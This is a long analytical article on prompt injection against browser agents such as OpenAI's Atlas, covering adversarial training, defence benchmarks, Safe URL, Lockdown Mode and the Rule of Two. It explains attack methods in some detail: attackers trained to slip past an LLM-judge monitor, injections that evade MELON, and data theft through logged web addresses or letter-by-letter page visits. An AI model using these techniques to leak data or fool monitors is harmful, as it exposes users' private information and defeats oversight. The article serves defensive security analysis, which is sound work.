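The training step uses adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on ones that beat it. The model practises on tasks whose pages or emails contain an injection, and training favours the runs in which it ignores the injection and still does what the user asked. The second condition is needed because an agent could resist every injection by ignoring everything on the page, including the prices, dates and buttons it needs for the job. OpenAI prioritised attacks that beat the current agent, and described the resulting resistance as "burned in" to the model.

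According to *PIPETTE* (2026), pairing an automated attacker with adversarial training is now common in industry and research because people can't write enough varied attacks by hand. Meta-SecAlign's developers relied on templated or hand-designed injections, which may help explain why AutoInject could get past it.

It is unclear whether the resistance extends to attacks the model wasn't trained on. Zenity Labs, a security vendor's research group, praised OpenAI's openness and called the loop the right direction. But it objected that red teaming and reinforcement learning "only cover what has already been seen", and that new wording and new multi-step attacks will always fall outside the training.

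The objection is a little too strong, since an automated attacker is meant to produce attacks that nobody has seen. The loop covers the attacks it can find, plus any others the model learns to resist by generalising from them. How far the model generalises depends on whether it learns to treat page content as data or only to recognise familiar attacks, a distinction drawn by Ye and colleagues.

*SecPO* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence on this point. It combines a new training objective with adversarial training on strong machine-written attacks, each the best of 240 tries. The strongest of three attack methods that adapt to their target succeeded 13.3% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The new objective accounts for part of the improvement, and 13.3% is still high for an agent with access to a bank account. Even so, a model that had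 only memorised its training attacks should have done much worse.

OpenAI used the attacks for more than training the model. A record of a successful attack shows each point where something could have stopped it, so it can also suggest improvements to the monitors, the safety instructions the model receives with each task, or the product's rules. A monitor can also fail against new attacks. When Wen and colleagues used a language model as a judge to detect RL-Hammer's injections, it flagged 85% of them. After they rewarded the attacker for getting past that judge, it flagged none, and the injections still worked in 97% of test cases.

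Outsiders would find this harder to do to Atlas because they couldn't query OpenAI's monitors directly and the company watches for people testing injections on its service. Wen and colleagues say their method's main limitation is the number of queries it needs, partly because a provider may notice and ban the account. OpenAI could do this to its own monitors without these obstacles, but it didn't say whether it had.

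The loop could also start with an outside attack. If OpenAI saw a new technique in use, it could reproduce it internally, have its automated attacker develop variations, and train against all of them. This would protect against similar wordings as well as the original, which partly answers Bargury's complaint about blocking prompts one at a time. OpenAI probably had few outside attacks to copy at first. In November 2025, it had written that it had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers.

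OpenAI claimed early success in discovering new attack strategies before they appeared in the wild. Staying ahead of outside attackers is easy while few of them are trying. The claim would be more convincing if OpenAI had described its discoveries in general terms after fixing them, so that others could check whether the same techniques appeared later.

### What OpenAI did not publish

The post gave no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks the attacker had found, how much computing power the training took, or how long each loop took, although it called the training "high-compute" and the loop "rapid". It mentioned no outside check of this work. Volvoikar (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms AI-Powered Browsers Leave You Vulnerable to Hackers*, pointed out that the company hadn't shared whether its updates had made successful attacks less likely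 in the real world.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to withhold some details, since a full description of a new class of attack could help people use it against other companies' agents, which hadn't received the same training. But publishing a success rate would help attackers very little. OpenAI had already published scores for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and repeating those tests before and after the December update would have shown whether the weak results on data theft had improved. OpenAI did publish failure rates against a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026.

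OpenAI also did not say whether the added security made the agent less useful. An agent trained heavily against injections may treat ordinary emails as possible attacks, since people often write emails that contain instructions. An agent that stops to ask about every request like "please forward this to the finance team" will protect its user but be tedious to use. A false-alarm rate would have shown how much usefulness, if any, OpenAI had traded for the added security.

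### Training an agent in a simulated web

A public experiment from October 2026 gives some idea of what a system like OpenAI's can achieve and how far to trust a simulator. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent entirely inside a simulated web. The simulator is a language model that reads the current page and the agent's action and predicts the next page. It can produce a page for any task, so the researchers didn't need to build a working website for each one.

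In the first stage of training, one model invented web tasks and the agent practised them without any attacks. The task-writing model received the highest reward for tasks the agent solved about half the time, so the tasks got harder as the agent improved. In the second stage, an attacker model could insert one injection into each run at a moment it chose.

An agent this small fails many tasks even when it isn't attacked, so Hashmi and colleagues designed the reward to avoid crediting the attacker for those failures. They took runs in which the agent had succeeded, replayed them up to the chosen moment, inserted the injection and let the agent continue. The attacker earned a reward only if the agent then failed the task.

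The agent was tested on 150 form-filling tasks, and another model judged whether it had completed each one. A harder test replaced the trained attackers with Kimi K3, a much more capable model that had not been used in the training.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Against the trained attackers | Against Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| After practice on ordinary tasks | 79.3% | 54.3% | not tested |
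| After adversarial training as well | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |

The training helped without making the agent worse at its ordinary work, and the improvement held up against an attacker the agent had never encountered. But the fully trained agent still failed more than two thirds of its tasks when Kimi K3 attacked it, even though Kimi K3 could insert only one injection per run.

Kimi K3 did much more damage than the attackers trained for the job, which supports OpenAI's view that the strength of the underlying model matters a great deal. Part of the difference was that Kimi K3 attempted an injection more often, in at least 95% of runs compared with 67% to 81% for the trained attackers. An outsider with a better model may therefore get past a defence that has stopped the defender's own attacker.

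Some of the improvement under attack came from the agent getting better at the tasks. Training without injections raised completion against the trained attackers by about six points, and adversarial training then added about three. When Hashmi and colleagues skipped the first stage, the agent was almost as resistant, at 57.0%, but its score without attacks was nearly five points lower. The first stage therefore seems to have mainly improved the agent's general ability to do the tasks.

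All the figures for agents under attack measure completed tasks, not safety. An agent that got confused and gave up would count as a failure here, even if the attacker gained nothing. OpenAI's attacker tried to make the agent do something more specific, such as send an email or make a bank transaction, and an agent may be much harder to steer than to disrupt.

The test in a real browser is the most useful part for judging OpenAI's method. Before training, the agent completed 74.9% of tasks in the simulated web but only 25.6% in Chromium, where a fixed program checked the submitted form. After practice on ordinary tasks, it reached 44.4% in the browser. The simulator accepted things the browser didn't, such as malformed actions, but the skills the agent learned did carry over.

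Hashmi and colleagues didn't run the adversarially trained agent in a real browser, so nobody knows whether its resistance to injections carries over. Their simulator also softened or dropped injections that wouldn't look plausible on the page and displayed only 72% to 81% of Kimi K3's injections, whereas a real web page displays whatever its author writes. OpenAI could test this transfer more easily than academic researchers because it had both the simulator and the finished browser, but it didn't report in its December post how many of the simulated attacks also worked in Atlas.

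## The concession that prompt injection may never be fully solved

In its December post, OpenAI went further than Stuckey had in October. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). It also wrote that "the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". OpenAI could train the agent to resist injections more often, but it would struggle to promise that the agent would resist every time. Still, OpenAI said it was optimistic that its rapid response loop could "materially reduce real-world risk over time".

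### Three claims that news reports ran together

The post supports the claims that prompt injection is unsolved now, that nobody will ever fully solve it, and, less directly, that the risk can still fall to a tolerable level. Each claim needs different evidence.

The claim that prompt injection is unsolved today is the easiest to establish, because one working attack on a current product is enough. OpenAI called the problem an "open challenge" that it expected to work on for years. Six months later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, still considered it an "unresolved problem".

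No test can confirm the prediction that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It depends on an argument that OpenAI didn't give about how language models work. OpenAI also hedged the prediction with "unlikely" and "fully".

Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on measured failure rates and on how much harm people will accept for a given task. OpenAI never called the risk tolerable, but it kept selling access to agent mode, so it presumably considered the risk acceptable for at least some uses. Without failure rates, nobody outside the company could check that judgment.

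Several news reports blurred these claims. VentureBeat called the threat "officially permanent", which presents a hedged prediction as fact. heise online's *OpenAI* said there were apparently "no prospects of real security", although OpenAI spent most of the post arguing that security could improve. The Decoder credited OpenAI with the explanation that language models can't reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. That explanation is probably right, but it doesn't appear in OpenAI's post.

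OpenAI's sentence about guarantees concerns only whether the agent will ignore hostile text. OpenAI could still guarantee limits on what the agent can reach, as in logged-out mode.

### Why training may never be enough

Two weeks before OpenAI's post, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar warning, in which David C wrote that it was "very possible" that developers would never mitigate prompt injection as completely as they can mitigate SQL injection. Researchers are trying to detect injections, train models to prioritize instructions over data, and mark which text is data. In his view, all of these approaches impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one.

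A parameterised query covers every possible input, whereas training can only show a model examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token messages, so developers have to hope that the model generalises from the tiny fraction it has seen.

David C suggested thinking of a language model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he called language models "inherently confusable" and advised developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging instead of looking for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also told readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

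This argument supports "never fully solved" quite well for current models, but it implies little about how rare successful attacks could become. A model can learn a distinction it doesn't start with, and the *ASIDE* results suggest changes to the architecture help. A failure rate of one in a million would be consistent with everything David C wrote. His argument also doesn't cover future systems that might process instructions and data separately.

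Another reason to expect the problem to last would apply even to a model that always knew where each piece of text came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it's a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The agent can't do this unless the sender's text influences its actions. Parameterised queries work because a visitor's search term should never act as a command, but an agent's user often wants something in an email or on a web page to determine the next action. The agent must therefore judge which outside requests to honour, and an attacker can try to exploit that judgement. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents, call this the deepest open problem in the area.

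### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

David C's post links to the most direct evidence on existing defences, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks.

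Each automated attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran versions based on reinforcement learning, evolutionary search in which a language model suggested changes, and gradients, which use the target model's internal calculations to choose better tokens. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and a prize fund that Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, put at $20,000.

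For most of the prompt injection defences, the table gives the share of test cases in which an automated attack reached its goal.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from the rest | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The system repeats the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on examples of attacks | 100% |
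| Meta-SecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | The system runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Meta-SecAlign is the most relevant to OpenAI's plans because it relies on training. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same test. Many successful injections read like routine office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of real mail. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

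MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text must have caused it. Attackers who knew how MELON worked evaded it with injections that took effect only in the normal run.

On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search method succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded every time. This somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, because 100% is the combined result of hundreds of people, and a typical participant would have done much worse alone.

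Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of help, including plenty of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, the score the detector gave each attempt. They tested whether anyone could break each defence and didn't measure how much effort it would take an ordinary criminal, so their figures are a poor guide to the risk from one stray malicious web page. But the figures show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is almost worthless as evidence about a determined attacker. Willison praised the paper but didn't share their hope that it would help produce reliable defences, at least any time soon.

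OpenAI knew about this work, since Nasr and a co-author, Kai Xiao, were employees. The findings are also less damaging to OpenAI's approach than they may seem. Nasr and colleagues draw on a decade of research into image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Meaningful robustness came from generating new attacks against the model throughout its training, and only against the kinds of attacks included. OpenAI's rapid response loop, which keeps training the agent against its best automated attacker, is much closer to this than Meta-SecAlign was. The results from human attackers are more worrying, because they suggest that an automated attacker misses attacks that people find.

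### Defences published since then

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tested this kind of training in September 2026. They trained an attacker and an agent, both starting from the same small open model, Qwen3.5-9B:

1. Two stronger models attacked the untrained agent, and the attacker learned from the attacks that worked.
2. The attacker and the agent trained against each other at the same time, which researchers call self-play. Each also faced saved earlier versions of its opponent, so that the agent wouldn't forget how to resist old attacks.
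3. The saved attackers then targeted two more capable models, and the agent learned to imitate the runs in which those models had safely finished the user's task.

In the self-play stage, the agent earned 1 point for finishing a task safely, lost 0.2 points for failing it without giving in to the attacker, and lost 1 point for giving in, even if it also finished the task. The attacker could inject text several times in one run and see how the agent reacted.

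| Agent | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained only on fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| After self-play | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| After imitating stronger models | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The second row shows the problem Nasr and colleagues had described. Training on fixed attacks cut the success of those attacks by more than half, but the success of adaptive attacks by only a quarter.

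The result in the last row is remarkable for such a small model, and it held up when Zhang and colleagues froze the finished agent and trained a new attacker specifically against it. That attacker never succeeded in more than 0.59% of cases. The agent did less well against repeated attempts. When four saved attackers each got two tries at every case, the share of cases with at least one successful attack rose from 0.25% to 4.97%.

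The model did worse still against an unfamiliar attacker. On AgentLAB, a separate public test, injections written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 14.1% of the time. The final training stage made little difference on this test, since the rate after self-play alone was 15.8%. Some of the drop to 0.2% therefore probably reflects practice against a familiar family of attackers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on a different model might find weaknesses that theirs missed. Training can therefore reduce successful attacks much more than the 2025 results suggested, but it is not yet close to guaranteeing protection.

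The defences that have stopped every attack in recent tests tend to rely on ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups by an adaptive attacker trying to make models reveal secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that succeeded used a program to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. When $n$ tries produce no successes, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is 0.02% here, but this bound only applies to attacks similar to the ones tested.

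A program can do this because it is given the exact secrets to look for. No equally simple check can determine whether the user wanted an agent to send a particular email. Code can guarantee safety where someone can define the harm in advance, which isn't possible for much of what people want from a browser agent.

### Whether prompt injection resembles a scam

The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison with scams and social engineering misleading because those exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. People can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can fix its model. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

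The cause is technical, but the two problems have more in common than this suggests. In March 2026, OpenAI described an injection that outside researchers had reported the year before. It was worded like an administrative notice, and it worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees. OpenAI wrote that filters that screen incoming text usually miss attacks this well developed. A new human assistant might well have fallen for it too. The agent in the meeting request example also has to decide, as a person would, whether a stranger's request is genuine.

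The best argument for the comparison is that institutions manage fraud without ending it. An accounts department limits how much one clerk can pay, asks for a second signature on large sums and phones the supplier before changing bank details, so it doesn't depend on every clerk spotting every fake invoice. Fraud continues, but most people still find email and bank cards worth using. David C's advice to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks takes the same approach. On this reading, the comparison puts the main burden on whoever designs the system, which is close to what The Decoder wanted.

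The comparison with scams is weakest on scale. If a scammer writes to a million people and 1% fall for it, there are 10,000 victims. If a million people have the same agent read their mail, and 1% of the injections an attacker might write can fool it, an injection picked at random would also claim 10,000 victims on average. But almost all of the harm would come from the rare injection that fools nearly every copy, and an attacker could find it by testing on their own account, then send only that one. In practice people's mailboxes and requests differ, so no injection would work on everyone. But in December OpenAI sent one retrained model to all Atlas users, so they shared its weaknesses.

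The comparison with scams is unfair to OpenAI in one respect. Once OpenAI knows about an attack, it can update every copy of the agent within days or weeks, but nobody can teach a whole population to recognise a new scam that quickly.

Fraud also has clearer lines of responsibility. A clerk who pays a fake invoice answers to an employer and can lose their job. Willison had pointed out in October that an agent faces no such consequences, and the bank or mail provider sees only an action from the customer's own session. Either the user or OpenAI has to bear the loss, and OpenAI didn't address which in its post. It is also hard to claim that a risk is under control, as banks can with card fraud, without figures for how often attacks succeed and what they cost.

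The Decoder concluded that agents are hard to justify for banking or confidential documents. It cited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which it said fell for targeted attacks "more than three times out of ten". This figure probably comes from results that Narisetty and colleagues also quote, in which attacks on agents doing programming work succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If so, "three out of ten" is the chance that at least one of ten attempts works, about seven times the chance for a single attempt.

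If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would mean a 99% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. The actual figure was 63%, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. That is still far too high for an agent that can move money, so The Decoder's conclusion holds for anyone an attacker has singled out.

### How researchers received the admission

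The admission surprised hardly anyone in the field. VentureBeat wrote that practitioners had known this for years, and Fortune (2025) had quoted Chalhoub in the week of the launch as saying that there would "always be some residual risks". Reactions differed mainly over what use the admission had.

VentureBeat found OpenAI's admission "refreshing" and read it as a sign that companies were deploying AI faster than they were defending it. In its survey of 100 technical decision-makers, only 34.7% said their organisation had bought dedicated defences against prompt injection. It also noted that OpenAI's advice left much of the responsibility with businesses and their users.

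Zenity Labs liked the post's openness but was much less happy with its advice to users. It found that Atlas did not always ask for permission before opening a link in a message. It also argued that an attacker who can influence the agent may be able to influence the wording of a confirmation request, so that the user approves something harmless-sounding and the agent does something else. Its parent company, Zenity, sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in such doubts, but this concern follows from the agent's design, because the same model reads the hostile text and writes the confirmation request.

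Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the cloud security company Wiz, judged an agent's risk by its autonomy and its access. Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security* places browser agents in the most dangerous category because they have a lot of both. OpenAI's advice fits this scheme, since logged-out mode reduces access, while confirmation requests and narrow instructions reduce autonomy. These measures also make the agent less useful, and Wiz described the trade-offs as "still very real". Wiz nevertheless welcomed companies' openness about the flaws and advised people to experiment with low-stakes tasks in a separate browser profile.

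Others took the admission as a reason to doubt the product. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that red teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Until then, he thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. He also suggested that the vulnerability could be called "a feature, not a bug", presumably because an agent has to let page content affect its behavior to be useful.

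Eriksen did not call for OpenAI to withdraw agent mode. The analyst firm Gartner was firmer that month, advising businesses' security chiefs to block AI browsers for the time being. Wiz worried that a blanket ban would make security teams look like obstacles to anything new. It preferred the advice of Kane Narraway, a security leader who thought companies should probably block the browsers for now but start planning for when they no longer could.

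## Defences that limit the damage of a successful injection

Eriksen had asked in December for much clearer limits on what agents may do. On 11 March 2026, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, writing for OpenAI, moved some way towards his position, arguing that defences can't rely only on filtering what an agent reads and that developers should design systems so that a successful attack does limited harm. Their post was mostly about what a fooled agent could still do, whereas OpenAI's December post had mostly been about making the agent harder to fool.

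This changed OpenAI's emphasis more than its policy. Atlas had offered logged-out mode since launch, and in November 2025 OpenAI had already listed link checks and sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment) among its protections. Shadwell and Spânu still expected a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a person would, but added that this isn't always feasible or cost-effective.

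### The customer-service comparison

Shadwell and Spânu compare an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for the company but deals with customers, some of whom make threats or falsely claim that a refund never arrived. The company gives the worker rules but assumes that some customers will get around them, so its software caps the refunds a customer can receive, regardless of what the worker believes.

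If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and each success causes a loss of $L$, the expected loss per attempt is $pL$. Training the model reduces $p$ and capping payments reduces $L$, and halving either halves the expected loss. But a cap holds up better when attackers adapt. Nasr and colleagues showed how far a determined attacker can push $p$ back up, whereas rewording an injection can't raise a limit that the payment software enforces. A fraudster can still get around a cap on each refund by claiming many refunds under different names.

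The comparison suits a company's support bot better than it suits Atlas. The company runs the refund system and can build the cap into it. The Atlas agent worked with the account owner's full powers on websites OpenAI did not control, such as the bank and the mailbox. Shadwell and Spânu advise developers to ask what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation. For Atlas, the nearest human equivalent is an assistant using the boss's login, and most websites have no special controls for that person.

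### Why filters miss well-made attacks

Some companies filter the text an agent receives from outside, sorting it into injections and ordinary content. Shadwell and Spânu think well-developed attacks get through these filters because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Their example is the email that fooled ChatGPT half the time. It targeted the deep research feature, which reads many sources and writes a report, rather than Atlas. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. It listed ordinary office tasks and included a request to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside site, supposedly for compliance. A filter that reads only the email can't verify whether the meeting took place or whether the company uses that site. The test favoured the attacker, since the user asked ChatGPT to check every source on the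 topic the email covered.

One later result seems to contradict Shadwell and Spânu. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of how rewording an injection affects whether agents leak secrets, describes a separate detector that caught every reworded attack with no false alarms. But as Nasr and colleagues showed, a perfect score on one set of attacks is limited evidence that a detector will catch others.

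The same study also tested instructions telling the agent to protect the secret. A rule against revealing it "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but the rate rose to 48.8% under a rule that named specific behaviours without this catch-all. Because the wording made such a large difference, it makes sense to look for limits that don't depend on it.

### Sources, sinks and web addresses

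Shadwell and Spânu borrow source-sink analysis from ordinary software security. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that does harm if misused. In the tax-documents case, the attacker's email is the source and the mailbox's send function is the sink.

Strangers write much of the web, so a browser agent can encounter malicious instructions almost anywhere. Guarding the sinks, meaning the actions an attacker could misuse, is therefore more practical than guarding the sources. OpenAI's stated aim is that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards". This is weaker than preventing them, because a harmful transfer that the user approves after a clear warning would still meet the aim.

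Opening a link is a less obvious sink. When a browser requests a page, it sends the full address to the website, which commonly logs it. An attacker can use an injection to make the agent add private information to the end of an address on the attacker's site, then read that information in the log. Loading an embedded image is enough, so the user may notice nothing. ShadowLeak, an attack on deep research that the security company Radware reported to OpenAI in June 2025, worked this way. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*, the data left from OpenAI's own servers, and the victim never had to open the email containing the injection. Radware had not seen anyone exploit it.

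OpenAI had known about this kind of leak since at least early 2023, when Johann Rehberger reported it and found little interest in fixing it. He recounts the history in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added a first check that December but did not make clear how it decided which addresses were safe. The security company Tenable (2025) found that the check always accepted links from bing.com. Bing uses such links to forward people to the sites it lists, so an attacker whose site was listed could get past the check.

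### How Safe URL works

OpenAI's replacement, Safe URL, doesn't depend on a list of trusted sites. In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), Shadwell and Spânu gave two reasons. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, as Bing did, and a strict list produces so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings. Safe URL checks the exact address:

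1. A crawler records addresses it finds on the public web, as a search engine does. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the record.
3. If it finds a match, the page or image loads without interruption.
4. If it finds none, it either tells the agent to try something else or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation and asks for confirmation.

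A web address ending in a user's tax number is very unlikely to have already appeared on the public web, so the check should stop it however persuasive the injection was. According to Embrace The Red, an address that the user typed into the conversation also counted as safe for that conversation.

In Atlas, Safe URL covered navigation and bookmarks. Bookmarks presumably mattered because the agent could save an address containing private information, which would leak when the user opened it. OpenAI wrote that in most of the attacks it knew of, training had already made the agent refuse, and that Safe URL handled the rare remaining cases. OpenAI gave no figures for either layer.

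*The Framing Gap* reports some outside evidence that ChatGPT was safer than the model alone. The model leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials when tested through OpenAI's programming interface, but ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 valid trials. With so few trials, ChatGPT's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT, so the protection may have come from Safe URL or from something else.

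### What Safe URL can't catch

The most direct way around an exact-address check is to use only addresses that pass it. If an attacker has a public page for each letter and digit, an injected agent can spell out a secret by visiting the pages in order. Each address passes because it is already in the record, but the order of the visits reveals the secret. Rehberger described the idea in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI's technical paper on Safe URL also acknowledges it.

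With $N$ such pages, each visit can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Thirty-six pages give about 5 bits, or one character per visit, so a six-digit code takes six visits and a 3,000-character letter takes 3,000. A larger set of pages, each standing for a word, would shorten the letter to about 500 visits. Safe URL makes stealing documents slow and conspicuous, but it protects short secrets such as login codes much less. Rehberger suggested stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell out a secret.

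Such leaks work in practice. Anthropic had a similar rule for its Claude chatbot, which could open only addresses the user had typed, addresses its search tool had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links, using a site that led Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer one letter at a time. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude from following links on the pages it opened, which would make little sense for a browser.

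Safe URL also doesn't cover other ways for data to leave. In the tax-documents attack, the agent sends an email from the user's own mailbox, so the only site it needs to visit is the mail provider's. OpenAI's description of the check doesn't suggest that it would detect this. That leaves the confirmation request or the model to stop the attack.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI had gone further a month before the March post. In OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 13 February, it announced an optional setting that shuts off many of ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. Lockdown Mode was at first available only on plans for large organisations, schools and healthcare. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small-business accounts. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists the restrictions:

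| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored | Searches, with results that may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT doesn't fetch them from the web and may not display them in answers | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep research | Off | |
| Agent mode | Off | |
| Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code | Users can't let the code it produces use the network | Canvas without network access |
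| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Files the user uploads |

Stored pages prevent leaks through web addresses because the request never leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's site can't log it. The rules for connected apps such as email depend on the type of account. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes to outside services where they conflict with its protections. In large organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow.

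OpenAI wrote in February that Lockdown Mode disables some features entirely when OpenAI can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". Agent mode is one of them, so OpenAI evidently had no such guarantee for the feature that Atlas subscribers were using on their own accounts. Willison (2026) drew a similar conclusion about ChatGPT as a whole. He liked Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could mislead, but he said its existence implies that the default settings don't robustly protect against determined data theft.

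OpenAI said most people do not need the mode, which it meant for users such as executives and security teams. Stuckey wrote that losing features was worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle. This division is reasonable if most attackers are opportunists, but it is less reassuring for an ordinary person whose former partner or business rival targets their mailbox.

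Even in the stricter mode, OpenAI doesn't promise that data can't escape. Fixed rules turn the features off every time, but that prevents theft only if OpenAI has found every way data can get out. Its help page warns that risk may remain through enabled apps, new techniques and unforeseen combinations of capabilities. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant for office work, had a flaw of the last kind in May 2026. Its agents could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and those messages could contain images that sent data to an attacker when the user opened the messages.

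### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode follows the reasoning behind what Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. He argued that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Nobody can reliably stop a model from following instructions in the content it reads, so he saw removing one of the three as the safe course. He considers outside communication the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

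Ten days after the Atlas launch, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extended the idea beyond data theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta recommends that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

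An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta partly modelled the rule on one for programmers of Chromium, the code Atlas is built on. Since 2019, as Willison noted, that rule has allowed them to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Agent mode had all three of Meta's properties whenever the user was signed in. Logged-out mode removes access to the user's accounts, much like Meta's example of a research assistant that runs in a browser without saved sessions. Lockdown Mode removes most outside communication. Removing the third property, untrustworthy inputs, would mean processing mail only from trusted senders such as close friends in Meta's example of an email assistant.

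Each version restricts the agent differently. An agent that reads only friends' emails can't sort out a crowded inbox, and one without access to accounts can't touch the inbox at all. Meta eases these restrictions by letting an agent change its properties partway through a session. It could search the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to private files. When planning a trip, the agent could research options and then check them against a private calendar, but the user would have to make the booking.

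Willison thought the Rule of Two was the best practical advice available, but he objected to the diagram in Meta's post, which originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. According to Willison, Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that the second property covers any system that matters to the user, even if it holds no private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

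Another objection is that removing capabilities is too drastic when several imperfect layers of defence might be enough. The Economist argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should copy Victorian bridge builders, who used more iron than they needed because they couldn't trust its quality. Willison replied that the approach doesn't suit security, where he considers 99% a failing grade. Unlike flaws in iron, attackers actively look for weaknesses in the defences.

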